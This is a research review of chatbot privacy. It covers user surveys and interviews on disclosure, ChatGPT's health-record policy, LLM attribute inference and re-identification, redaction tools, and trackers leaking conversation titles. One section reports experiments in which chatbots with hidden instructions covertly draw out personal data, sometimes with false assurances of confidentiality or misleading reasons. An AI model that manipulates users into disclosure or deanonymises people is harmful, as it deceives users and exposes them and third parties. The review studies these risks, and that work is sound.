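| Where ChatGPT can use connected records | Only in the health space | In any chat, with permission | In any chat, with permission |
| Memories from health conversations | Stay in the health space | Can carry over to other chats | Can carry over to other chats |
| Training on conversations that use the records | No | No, whatever the user's settings | Yes, if the user's settings allow it |

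OpenAI still does not train its models on the synced records themselves. But if a user asks about her cholesterol and ChatGPT repeats the result from her record, OpenAI can now train on that conversation unless she has opted out. OpenAI had promised users who connected their records in July that it would not train on such conversations.

The default permission has also changed. In July, ChatGPT asked before using connected records. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the default is now to "Allow low-risk actions", which presumably includes reading them. Users can have ChatGPT always ask, and they can keep health memories apart from other chats by creating a project with its own memory. If they disconnect a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything from it that already appears in a conversation remains until they delete that conversation.

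## Interviews and surveys on why people disclose

Chat logs show what people told a chatbot, but not why they told it or what they thought would happen to the information. So after reading the ShareGPT conversations, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 people in July and August 2023. Eighteen used ChatGPT and one used Microsoft's Bing chat. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment materials to avoid attracting mainly people who already worried about it.

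Each participant brought at least three of their own conversations, preferably ones they considered personal, and could remove anything they didn't want the researchers to see. They explained what they had wanted from the chatbot and whether sharing the details had bothered them. They then drew a diagram of what they thought happened to their words, and the interviewer explained how such systems usually work. People probably answer more accurately when asked about a real conversation than about privacy in general. But participants chose which conversations to bring, and one eligible person withdrew over concerns about sharing sensitive data, so the most sensitive disclosures are probably missing.

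### The trade-off between usefulness and privacy

All 19 participants considered whether the chatbot could do what they wanted. One man gave ChatGPT his detailed diagnosis only after it had confirmed that it could explain the results. A woman who wanted help with her CV felt she had to include her work history because ChatGPT would be no use without it. Eight accepted the privacy risk in return for the benefits, and one of them called this "a fair game". Five avoided certain tasks because of the risk. Three did both, so the decision depended on the task as well as the person. One of the three used a chatbot for casual talk and as a kind of therapist, but was not comfortable telling it about his household's income or his children. He asked for financial advice in general terms, found the answers less helpful and gave up.

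Convenience could lead people to share more or less. One participant uploaded original research data to Claude because it accepted documents so easily, while the woman with the CV pasted in only parts of it because selecting the whole text was too much trouble.

Fifteen of the 19 participants had also tried to protect their privacy manually. Ten left out or falsified details, including one who named a different college from the same university system. Three cleaned up text copied from elsewhere, and four asked only for general advice. Some of these precautions work much better than others. The woman with the CV described the structure of her company's dataset instead of sharing it, so ChatGPT never received the data. Another participant pasted in his unpublished paper a few sentences at a time so that ChatGPT would not remember all of it, but the provider stores every piece under the same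 account.

### What users believe happens to their words

The diagrams showed that some participants misunderstood how chatbots produce answers. Eight thought ChatGPT searched the internet or a database for keywords and combined the results. Four saw the process as more or less magic. Six, all with a technical background, understood that a trained model generates the answer word by word.

Participants also had different ideas about how the company reused their messages. Ten thought their words could become training data, though two of them believed the training affected only their own version of the model. Eight thought the company used their messages only to judge the quality of the model's answers. One of these eight could not see how a zip code in her prompt could affect a later answer, so she had no reason to expect that a model might memorise personal details and repeat them to a stranger.

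Only three of the 19 participants raised memorisation before the interviewer did. One said that when he typed a classmate's name into a code editor, the AI assistant Copilot added the classmate's school ID, though the number might have come from a file on his own computer. After the interviewer explained memorisation to the other 16, four became more concerned, and three of those four said they might share less in future.

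Fourteen of the 19 participants did not know they could opt out of training. In 2023, opting out through ChatGPT's settings also turned off chat history, which several participants wanted to keep. A separate form let users opt out and keep their history, but OpenAI linked to it from a help article, and none of the participants found it. OpenAI has since separated the two settings.

*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) tested similar beliefs in a survey of 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly. Only 61 (29%) knew about the training opt-out, and 15 (7%) had used it. At least 46 of the 61 had not used it, although the paper reports 41. The researchers then showed participants mock-ups of privacy settings and asked what each setting would do. Slightly over half correctly said that opting out of training would apply only to future use of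 their data, but 36% thought it would also remove what the model had already learned from them. When chats were deleted, 43% expected the model to lose what it had learned from those chats within days.

Deleting chats was the most common precaution, taken by 31% of participants. It removes the conversation from the history, which helps keep it from a partner or colleague who uses the same computer. It doesn't remove a diagnosis from a model that has already been trained on the chat.

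### Reasons for disclosure in different scenarios

Malki and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to share 12 types of information if it were relevant to their task. The table shows the proportion who were "not at all willing" for the types closest to the disclosure scenarios.

| Scenario | Information | Not at all willing |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work content | 48% |
| Medical | Health and medical history | 21% |
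| Financial | Budget and purchases | 28% |
| Financial | Credit score | 51% |
| Financial | Banking details | 93% |
| Personal | Personal life and relationships | 33% |
| Personal | Identifiable contact details | 66% |

People were thus more willing to share their medical history than their work. In *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026), 70% of the 267 American chatbot users surveyed were hesitant to share medical information, which seems to contradict this. But the researchers asked which details people hesitated to share, without giving them a task that required those details. A patient can hesitate to mention an illness and still mention it to understand a test result. The sample was also unusual, because the researchers recruited volunteers through social media and friends, and 84% had at least a bachelor's degree.

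At work, people disclose information to finish a task, and they hold back mainly because of their employer's rules. Five of Zhang and colleagues' participants said they were careful with company data because of workplace policies or confidentiality agreements, though one participant forgot that he was not allowed to share his company's data. Such rules give employees a reason not to share even when they see no danger, which may help explain why so many people in the British survey would not share work content.

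There is much less evidence on legal disclosures. Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 12.7% had discussed legal guidance, compared with 47.0% for health and 35.3% for personal finances. People with a legal problem may turn to a chatbot because lawyers are expensive, but we can't confirm that from these figures. Attorneys who paste in client documents presumably want to save time, like other people at work.

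Cost is one reason people disclose medical details to chatbots, at least in mental health. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Ten described professional care as too expensive or otherwise out of reach. Others had few friends, lived far from a therapist, or thought their problems were too minor for therapy. One woman felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it was not a person and would not judge her.

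Mistaken beliefs also encouraged these disclosures. Seven of the 21 assumed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or similar rules protected their conversations. One reasoned that she had always signed confidentiality papers with a therapist and had presumably agreed to something similar when she accepted ChatGPT's terms. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises another team's survey of 846 Chinese adults about medical chatbots. Many participants worried about privacy but disclosed personal information anyway, because it was convenient and because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that the chatbot would keep it confidential.

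*Engagement-Optimized Care* draws on interviews in which people described telling chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and it calls their sense of privacy illusory. That is true of privacy from the company, but many people mainly want privacy from someone they know. One of Kwesi and colleagues' participants did not want to burden his wife with his worries about his weight. If he tells ChatGPT instead, she won't hear about them unless she gets into his account, so he gets the privacy he wanted, though he gives up some privacy from a company he had probably thought about much less.

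People distinguish between financial details a thief could use and circumstances an adviser would need to know. Almost everyone in the British survey refused to share banking details, but most were at least slightly willing to share a budget. Withholding banking details is a sensible protection against fraud, but it does less to prevent embarrassment, because a list of purchases can reveal a gambling habit without an account number.

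Companionship can itself be the benefit of personal conversations with a chatbot. Six of Zhang and colleagues' participants treated a chatbot as a friend, pen pal or therapist. One told it that he missed his dead brother, and it asked him for memories of his brother. "He wanted to know everything," the man said of the chatbot, apparently with pleasure.

### The harms users name and overlook

Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, studied concerns that people raised without prompting from a researcher. They collected about 2.5 million posts from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to July 2024. They trained a classifier on 1,200 hand-labelled posts and used it to identify 30,240 posts about security or privacy. They read 440 of these closely to develop categories and used GPT-4o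 to sort the rest. A post could belong to several categories.

| Concern | Share of security and privacy posts |
|---|---|
| What data the company collects | 43.7% |
| Security | 28.9% |
| How the company uses the data, including training and sharing | 22.5% |
| Transparency and user control | 11.1% |
| Compliance with privacy law | 9.6% |
| How long the company keeps the data | 9.5% |

These posts made up only 1.2% of the forum, so the table shows which worries came up when people discussed privacy, not how many users worried. Some posts were about work, including one in which a person asked whether lawyers who used AI tools were breaking client confidentiality. Others were about insurers and lenders, including one in which a person feared that an insurer or a bank might turn down a user after learning that they had been suicidal.

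Ali and colleagues class some of the concerns as misconceptions, such as the belief that ChatGPT reads a phone's GPS location without permission. One user became suspicious when ChatGPT guessed the right town. But OpenAI does collect approximate location, so this user may have been right that the company knew roughly where they were, even if it didn't use GPS.

In the British survey, Malki and colleagues described ten possible events and asked participants how worrying each would be. The share who were quite or very concerned was 63% for a cyberattack that leaked chats, 59% for companies selling financial predictions that affected a user's credit score, 52% for health advertising based on chats, and only 9% for training on chats. Three-quarters had already heard of training, compared with a fifth for the credit-score example. The survey may therefore have caused some of the concern by describing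 a frightening event that most participants had never considered. The credit-score example also had an obvious victim, unlike the researchers' description of training.

Thirteen of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed feared that employers, insurers or other third parties would get their chats about mental health, while five focused on hackers. People who feared hackers tended to leave out identifying details, but those who feared employers and insurers seldom took any precautions. The researchers use "intangible vulnerability" to describe people's tendency to recognise emotional disclosures as personal while struggling to imagine how anyone could exploit them. People can more easily picture how a stolen card number leads to missing money than how a remark about panic attacks could lead to a lost job, even if they fear losing the job.

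Three of Zhang and colleagues' participants did not want other people to find out that they had used AI, a harm that the companies could hardly cause by themselves. This worry matches the entries on plagiarism and reputation in the typology of disclosure scenarios. Three participants, including one of those three, feared that somebody would steal their ideas, which the typology covers only indirectly, under confidential business information.

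Only seven of the 19 interviewees talked about sharing other people's information. Four were more careful with it than with their own, and one said "That's not my decision to make." The other three were less concerned. One had shared research data that included participants' full names and experiences, and considered this acceptable because she had no commercial motive. But she did not like the idea of someone else sharing her data, because she worried about how an AI would judge her.

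The surveys add little about sharing other people's details, because their questions mostly concern the user's own data. Malki and colleagues' list has no item for a relative's illness or a client's debts. In the American survey, 35.3% hesitated to share their favourite family member and 30.5% their favourite friend, compared with 5.3% for their favourite snack. The paper's text presents these figures as willingness, but the question was about hesitation. People could have been trying to protect their friends and relatives, but some may have been protecting themselves, since 27.8% also hesitated to share their favourite teacher and such names are common answers to account security questions.

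### A competing list of harms and risks

Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo (2024), in *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI*, organised users' concerns differently. They interviewed 13 people who had used two chatbots, analysed the interviews and chat logs, and identified nine harms and nine risks. They define harms as the bad consequences of a privacy violation, and risks as threats that could exploit a weakness and lead to a violation. They started from Solove's 2006 taxonomy, which has 16 problems in four groups. The table applies these groups to chatbots and adds the nearest entry in Zhang and colleagues' codebook.

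| Group | Example with a chatbot | Nearest entry in the codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | A user feels pressed to answer the chatbot's unwanted questions | None as a harm, though the codebook notes that people share more over several rounds |
| Processing information | A company reuses chats for a purpose the user did not expect | Targeted advertising, under the life-related context |
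| Spreading information | Someone reveals a confidence or threatens to | Leaks that damage a reputation, a relationship or a legal case |
| Invading someone's life | A chatbot manipulates a user into disclosing more | Autonomy harm, which the codebook lists only for people in medical conversations |

Solove's taxonomy groups privacy problems by what somebody does to a person or her information, while the codebook groups them by what the user was doing when she disclosed it. Under Solove's categories, the nurse who pasted in an email about a patient with HIV breached confidentiality, whatever she was asking for. A coder who uses the codebook and goes by her task can miss the harm to the patient. Solove's approach is better here and more useful for examining a company's practices. But a label such as "secondary use" does not describe what the patient stands to lose. It is also no use for warning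 the nurse before she presses Enter, which a program that recognised her topic and task could do. Neither the typology nor a list based on 13 interviews can show which harms are most common.

### Whether users are accepting a fair bargain

Tran and colleagues found that 82% of their respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive, a larger share than for emails or social media posts. Nearly half (47%) had discussed their health with ChatGPT, so at least 29% must have done so while also considering such conversations sensitive. People also tell doctors sensitive things, so this overlap alone is not a contradiction.

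The gap between concern and precautions is clearer. In the American survey, 61% were uncomfortable sharing personal information with chatbots, and 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation. In the British survey, only 7% had opted out of training. The questions and countries differ, so these figures do not measure how many people failed to act on their intentions. Measuring that would require comparing the same people's answers, settings and chat logs. People also forget what they typed or give the answer they think a researcher wants, and surveys of current users leave out anyone whose worries kept them from using a chatbot.

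One interpretation of the gap is that users have considered the exchange and find it fair. Zhang and colleagues explained memorisation to 16 people, and 12 were no more worried afterwards. Most of the British users who knew they could opt out of training did not do so, and five of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed hoped their data would help others with similar problems. Users also reject some exchanges, and Tran and colleagues' respondents were on average unwilling to give a chatbot access to their search history, emails or device, even for a premium subscription worth $200 a month.

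The other interpretation is that users don't know enough to judge the trade-off. Seventeen of the 21 mental health users had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used their data, and 13 had never read a privacy policy. Some people who appeared to accept the trade-off had given up on protecting their privacy. Nine of Zhang and colleagues' participants justified sharing personal information partly by saying it was already available elsewhere. Kwesi and colleagues add that someone in distress may take whatever relief is available and think about the risks later, if at all.

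Both interpretations fit some users. Someone who knows that a company trains models on chats and lets it use her recipe questions has made a reasonable choice. Someone who describes her addiction because she thinks HIPAA protects the conversation has not accepted the actual terms, since she doesn't know them. The memorisation result is weak evidence that more information wouldn't change her mind. Several participants dismissed memorisation because they thought they had shared nothing sensitive, but she has. Learning that HIPAA doesn't protect the conversation would also probably matter more to her than a remote chance that a model would repeat her words.

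Better information alone would not be enough, because the company decides which choices to offer. *Engagement-Optimized Care* describes one participant who chose Claude for mental health conversations, trusting its privacy protections more than ChatGPT's, and others who used temporary chats, but all of them depended on the options companies provided. Tran and colleagues also asked respondents to rate 30 hypothetical cases each in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details affected the ratings. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company had no detectable effect. This is surprising if privacy depends on the setting, though people rating 30 similar cases may have looked mainly for the word "consent".

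Disclosure is hardest to defend when the information belongs to someone else. The woman who wanted help with her CV was comfortable sharing other people's details and didn't mind if they shared hers. She considered this a fair exchange, but nobody had asked the other people whether they agreed to it.

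## Experiments on drawing out, inferring and withholding personal details

Chat logs suggest that people disclose more towards the end of long conversations, and users say they disclosed details to get better answers. Unlike these kinds of evidence, experiments can establish how much the chatbot's own behaviour contributes, because researchers decide which chatbot each person talks to. However, study participants usually have less at stake than someone with a frightening test result.

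### Chatbots built to collect personal details

Anyone can write hidden instructions for a chatbot and publish it on a platform such as OpenAI's GPT Store, which hosts more than three million chatbots. A 2025 trial, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested the effect of instructing chatbots to collect personal details. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, one for each combination of four conversational styles and three open models. Participants thought they were giving feedback on a chatbot and learned the real purpose afterwards. They could discuss whatever they liked. A language model then counted the personal details in each conversation.

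| Style | What the chatbot did | Details collected | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chatted, with no instruction to collect anything | Almost none | Trustworthy |
| Direct | Asked for details openly | Most, level with user-benefit | Risky, with too many irrelevant questions |
| User-benefit | Helped with the request, then asked | Most, level with direct | Much the same as direct |
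| Reciprocal | Also offered sympathy, stories and assurances of confidentiality | Fewer than direct, many more than ordinary | About as trustworthy as ordinary |

An effect size follows from the researchers' test statistic, H, which compares participants' ranks when they are put in order of how many details they gave:

η² = (H − groups + 1) / (participants − groups) = (218.96 − 4 + 1) / (502 − 4) ≈ 0.43

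The style therefore had a large effect, accounting for about 43% of the variation in ranks. Much of this was probably because the ordinary chatbot seldom asked for personal data. The three collecting styles asked about equally often, so the differences between them are better evidence that style matters. By the same calculation, the choice of model accounted for only about 2%. The largest model collected the most, perhaps because it tended to ask several questions at once.

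Many more people also gave personal data when asked in conversation than when asked on a form. When the researchers offered people a more personalised chat in return for filling in a voluntary form, 24% gave any personal data, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a chatbot designed to collect it. Most of what they gave was fairly mundane, most often age, hobbies and country, and much less often health and income.

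Some of the information participants gave was also false. The researchers checked a sample of conversations against the profiles that participants had already given Prolific, the site that recruited them, and confirmed 40 cases of invented details. Of these, 33 involved the direct or user-benefit chatbots, 4 the reciprocal ones and 3 the ordinary ones. The raw counts therefore overstate how much more real information the direct and user-benefit chatbots collected. The reciprocal chatbots collected fewer details, but a larger share of them were true, which would make them more useful to anyone trying to identify or impersonate a person.

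Participants expressed discomfort in 34% of conversations with the direct chatbots and 19% with the user-benefit ones. One said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbots, although a few people found the stories about others' experiences inauthentic.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, tested chatbots that covertly sought personal information. They recruited 84 people in China, with an average age of 24 and mostly technical backgrounds. Each participant held nine conversations about study, work or daily life. Some chatbots sought any personal information, while others sought a specific kind, such as financial or medical details. Four used a single persuasive style, one switched between styles at random, and one adapted its style to the user's replies. The comparison chatbot also sought information covertly but used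 none of the styles.

When the chatbots sought a specific kind of information, the adaptive one obtained it in 73.3% of conversations and the comparison chatbot in 32.7%. A style based on misleading reasons succeeded in 63.3%, and the other styles in 46.2% to 56.8%. The adaptive chatbot's rate is 124% higher than the comparison chatbot's, but the paper's headline increase of 205.4% is based on two different averages, 61.7% and 20.2%. It is unclear why the comparison chatbot has two success rates.

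The reported effect size for style is large (a partial η² of 0.289), but seven chatbots and two kinds of goal make 14 conditions, with only about six people in each. The statistical test also seems to treat several conversations with the same person as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

The researchers conclude from ratings and comments that participants did not detect the manipulation. People described the chatbots as competent and warm, and one found it hard to refuse such an enthusiastic helper. Participants trusted the adaptive chatbot at least as much as the comparison one. But the comparison chatbot also pried, so these ratings do not show whether people could tell a prying chatbot from an honest one.

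The chatbots obtained login details or similar information in about 44% of the conversations in which they sought it. The researchers did not check whether any of it was real, and the false names in the other trial suggest that some of it may not have been. In one conversation, a student gave a phone number to receive study reminders that the chatbot had no way of sending. In another, the chatbot's reason for requesting a work password sounded plausible, but the participant refused because company policy forbade sharing it.

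Both experiments tested chatbots designed to pry, so they do not show that ChatGPT or Claude pries. The ordinary chatbot in the larger trial collected almost no personal details. This suggests that personal details build up in real conversations more because of the problems people bring than because of how the chatbot behaves, although the participants had no pressing problem.

### Guessing facts that nobody stated

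Language models can infer personal details that a writer never mentioned. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, income and location. In one illustration, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. GPT-4's first guess was correct for 85.5% of attributes overall, from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex.

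The researchers counted GPT-4's answer as correct if it matched their own, which they based on the same comments and the names of the forums. They included only attributes they were fairly sure of, about two of a possible eight per person. The 85% figure therefore covers only details that a careful human reader could infer, not everything about a stranger. GPT-4 usually inferred these details too, at about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers also built a chatbot that steered conversations towards clues to such details, but for ethical reasons they tested it only on simulated users. It guessed their location, age and sex correctly 59% of the time.

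Models have improved greatly since 2023, and researchers have found clues to personal details in other kinds of data. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini correctly identified people's age group 41% of the time from the advertisements they had seen. Always guessing the most common group would have been correct 21% of the time.

People find it hard to predict what a model could infer. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults four short texts each and asked which of eight attributes a model could infer. Participants spotted the attribute that each text revealed 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Someone who leaves out her employer's name might not notice that her complaint about a night shift reveals her job.

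### Working out who someone is

Inferred facts can also lead to a name. Suppose a woman mentions in one chat that she lives near the ferry to a certain island, in another that she is a vet, and in a third that she has twin boys. In a fourth, she asks how to cut down on drinking. If the ferry identifies her town, and the town has 40,000 residents, perhaps 20 are vets. If one vet in a hundred has twin boys, the chance that none of the other 19 does is 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%. Anyone who obtained the four chats without her name could probably still find her, and would then know about the drinking.

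*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic estimate that zip code, date of birth and gender together are enough to single out 87% of Americans. The newer experiments use loose descriptions in ordinary prose instead of precise database facts like these.

Li matched 6 of 24 scientists' interviews from Anthropic's collection to publications, and each attempt took about four minutes. Some of the publications were single-author dissertations, which identified the interviewee, while others only narrowed the search to a list of co-authors. In several interviews, the project could be identified only by combining details from multiple answers, which accumulated as Anthropic's AI interviewer asked follow-up questions. Details accumulate in much the same way when a chatbot user explains a problem step by step.

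Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Consent is a good answer if the participants understood that someone might identify them. Li doubts they did, because the script for another group in the same collection included a promise that nothing its members shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

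Lermen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 33 of the scientists. Their system named 11 people, and the researchers judged 9 of the matches to be correct. That is 27% of the interviews attempted and 7% of all 125 scientists, close to the 25% and 5% in the earlier study. The researchers could not fully verify the matches in either study.

Lermen and colleagues also tested the system on people whose identities they already knew. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked the system to identify them. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers accept that these users were easier to identify than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying hard to stay anonymous.

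Providers already know who their account holders are, so re-identification matters more when chats leave the company without names attached, and for people mentioned in them, who may have no account. Participants in the 2025 trial had consented to the possible release of an anonymised version of their conversations, but the researchers kept the conversations private because of this risk. They could easily replace an address, but not a career history with enough dates to identify one person.

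### Warning users and rewording their messages

A warning might help people who cannot tell what their words reveal. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a copy of ChatGPT's interface that showed a panel when someone tried to send a name, address, social security number or similar detail. Users could remove the item, replace it with a fake one, make some items vaguer, or send the message unchanged. Ten computer science students did a set of tasks without the panel and a comparable set with it a few days later.

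Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy. With it, nine tried to send the chatbot text containing sensitive details, and eight of those nine anonymised at least some of what the panel flagged. Four also began removing details by hand before sending. The study was qualitative, so it gives no effect size. The session with the panel always came second, so some of the change could have come from practice or from guessing what the researchers were interested in, though it is unlikely that all of it did.

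The researchers deliberately left health and financial details unflagged, and only one student looked for them. Four others noticed such details, including a bank account number, or suspected that the panel had missed something, but did nothing about it. If the nurse had used this panel, it would have flagged her colleague's signature but not the patient's HIV. She might reasonably have concluded from that that the rest of the email was safe to send.

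Several students worried that removing details would make the chatbot's answer worse. The researchers did not measure this, but it sometimes happened. The panel replaced every name with the same fake name, so the chatbot could no longer distinguish between the people in a set of emails.

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* measured how removing personal details from prompts affects the quality of answers. GPT-5 maintained the quality of its answers across four sets of prompts with 85.7% of the personal details redacted. Smaller open models maintained quality only with less redaction. These are best-case results, because the researchers searched through different versions of each prompt to find the one that revealed least and still worked, which a user cannot do before sending a prompt. When the researchers asked models to predict which details a prompt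 could do without, the models tended to make details vaguer when they could have removed them altogether. Redaction can therefore have little effect on quality, but it is difficult to know in advance which details to cut.

Rewording a message to prevent inference is harder still. Wang and colleagues told participants which attribute each text gave away and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. Their rewrites prevented a model from inferring the attribute in 28% of cases, compared with 50% for ChatGPT's rewrites. Rescriber, a tool that detects and replaces personal information, detected something in 78% of the texts. It prevented the inference in 24% of those when it used placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer terms, or about 19% and 9% of all the texts. Rescriber's makers designed it to remove explicit details, so the comparison is a little unfair.

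Most participants changed the wording but left the clue in place. In one text, the phrase "driving them around" implied that the writer drove a taxi. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still implied the job, while ChatGPT removed the driving altogether. In a sample of the rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, omission 63% and generalisation 67%. The researchers had picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures for the sample, so these percentages are useful only for comparing the methods.

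Successful rewrites moved somewhat further from the original meaning than failed ones, but even they usually scored above 0.9 on a similarity measure where 1 means almost identical. The study did not test whether a chatbot would answer the rewrites as well as the originals. Using ChatGPT to hide something from a chatbot company is also a problem, because the user has to give OpenAI the original text first.

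Automatic redaction leaves indirect clues behind. Staab and colleagues used a Microsoft tool to remove places, names, dates, numbers and organisations from the Reddit comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high for text without place names. The tool worked best when people had stated a fact outright, and made much less difference when the clue was a local expression or a habit.

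### From invented details to real conversations

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings in people's own ChatGPT and Claude conversations. For two weeks, 45 frequent users in the United States ran a browser extension that checked each exchange for 14 kinds of problem, including the disclosure of private information, but showed warnings only in the second week. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in their behavior. The extension detected a problem in 43.2% of exchanges in the first week and 43.9% in the second.

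This result looks less encouraging than the students' response to the panel, but the two tools worked differently. The panel stopped a message before it was sent and let users remove a detail in a couple of clicks. The extension showed its warnings after the chatbot had replied, when the provider already had the text. Most of those warnings were also about the chatbot's answers, and the most common kind flagged possibly invented facts. Warnings shown before sending might work better in daily use, though people could start to ignore them after many messages. The extension also created a privacy risk of its own, because by default it sent ChatGPT conversations to an Anthropic model for checking and Claude conversations to an OpenAI one.

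The experiments on drawing out details could overstate or understate how much people disclose to chatbots. People may tell a university's chatbot more than they would tell a stranger's because they trust the researchers. But many participants in the larger trial lied about facts that Prolific already held, so they did not trust the researchers completely. They also had little reason to be truthful, since someone paid to chat for a few minutes loses nothing by inventing a name, whereas a man who wants his test results explained has to give the real results. A single session also cannot show what happens after months with a sympathetic chatbot. Karnam and colleagues found more personal data in real exchanges where people treated ChatGPT as a companion, which fits the success of the reciprocal style, but those users had chosen that kind of conversation.

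The inference and re-identification results depend less on how people behave in a laboratory, because the Reddit comments and the scientists' interviews were real. The rewording test is further from ordinary use because its texts were synthetic and participants knew which fact to hide, whereas a user would first have to realise that there was something to hide.

The students who used the panel worked with documents the researchers had supplied, so a leak would not have harmed them. This probably made them more careless than they would be with their own medical letters. One student admitted to being more careful with her own contact details than with someone else's, "which is not good", although another did not mind sharing his own. The task is quite realistic, however, for someone who pastes in a client's contract or a colleague's email, because those details also belong to other people.

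## Measurements of trackers and advertising on chatbot sites

A chatbot's web page can send out information that its user never sees. OpenAI's cookie policy does not make clear whether the advertising companies it lists learn what people talk about in their chats. In 2026, two research teams looked into this by chatting on dozens of sites and recording what their browsers sent.

### How a tracker receives part of a conversation

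Suppose a man creates an account on a chatbot site and asks, "Can my landlord evict me while I'm in hospital for depression?" The site includes a tracker from an advertising company. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, describe how such a company could connect the question to him:

1. His browser loads the page and runs the tracker's code, which stores a cookie containing a unique number.
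2. He types his email address into the registration form. The code monitors the form and sends the address to the company, along with the number.
3. He asks his question. The site answers and gives the conversation a title, perhaps "Eviction During Hospital Stay for Depression", which appears on the browser tab.
4. He opens an older conversation and then comes back to this one. The tracker treats this as a visit to a new page and reports the page's title, again with the number.
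5. The company matches the two reports and now has his email address next to a summary of his problem.

Chatbot sites generate a page title from what the user typed, so trackers that collect page titles collect a summary of a private question. Trackers collected titles long before chatbots existed, but on a shop's website the title is usually a product name, which reveals little about the visitor. Bekos and colleagues think the collection on chatbot sites is mostly inadvertent, because companies install the same tools they would use on any other site.

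Trackers usually also report the page's address. On most chatbot sites, the address contains a random identifier, which doesn't reveal the conversation's subject but lets the tracking company recognise the same conversation later. If the conversation is public, the company may also be able to open it. You.com put the user's question in the address, so any tracker that reported the address also reported the question.

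A tracker can also collect the typed text through session replay, which records what appears on the page. Website owners use the recordings to see where visitors get stuck. Microsoft's session replay service, Clarity, reads the visible text and the contents of form fields. On the chatbot sites ZenoChat and Writesonic, it captured the user's question before the site had generated a title.

Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracking Conversations* that Claude and Mistral used a customer-support widget from the company Intercom, which received the user's name and email address as soon as the chat page loaded, even if the user never clicked on the widget. Other sites sent a hash of the email address, which is a code calculated from it. A stranger cannot read the address from the code, but the same address produces the same code on every site, so an advertising company can use it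 to recognise a person.

### One question on 20 chatbots

In April 2026, Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots. They used new accounts and the Chrome browser, which lacked the built-in tracking protection of Safari and Firefox. They recorded the traffic until each chatbot had finished answering, then searched it for the question, words from the question, the conversation's title and web address, and the user's name and email address, including compressed and hashed versions.

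Seventeen of the 20 chatbots shared some data with an outside company. All 17 used analytics services, and 12 also contacted advertising services. One of them, SeaArt, contacted 13 advertising companies in a single session. Fifteen chatbots shared the conversation's address or identifier. The researchers count Gemini among these 15 but also report that it contacted only Google's own services, so the number that shared this information with an outside company may be 14.

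Three chatbots (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable conversation text to Microsoft through Clarity. The text included the exact question and parts of the answer, such as a list of pharmacies that sell pregnancy tests. Genspark also sent the question to Google Maps to display a map of nearby results. All three companies named some outside recipients in their privacy policies but left out Clarity.

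Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai were the only three chatbots that contacted no outside company. This is not very reassuring for Gemini and Meta AI, because they belong to advertising companies, the kind of company from which a user may want to keep a possible pregnancy private. Gemini sent the page title to Google Analytics, but the researchers did not count this as sharing with an outside company because Google owns both. Duck.ai does more to protect privacy, because it removes the user's IP address before passing questions to the companies that run the models.

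### Several conversations on 42 platforms

Jazlan and colleagues stopped recording after one answer, so they could have missed titles that a tracker collected later. Bekos and colleagues tested 25 general chatbots and 17 services for health, law or education between May 6 and May 20, 2026. On the general chatbots, they asked about the weather in one chat and a dentist in another, then switched between the chats. They asked the specialised services one ordinary question and one sensitive one, for example about immigration status or anxiety medication.

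Twenty-one of the 42 platforms leaked conversation titles to trackers, and nine leaked the exact prompt. Both figures appear to include the homework service iAsk twice, once for its normal mode and once for a "companion" mode that offers emotional support, while the total of 42 includes it once. Counting it once would lower the figures to 20 and eight.

The researchers then repeated the test on nine of the general chatbots, using a browser modified to log each piece of code that read the page. Six leaked a title or prompt as soon as the user sent a question, and all nine leaked a title when the user opened an existing conversation. Three of the nine would therefore have passed a test that ended after one prompt, which supports the researchers' criticism of such tests. Deleting a conversation caused one more leak, in which a tracker on Writesonic reported the title.

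| | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 20 popular chatbots | 25 general chatbots and 17 specialised services |
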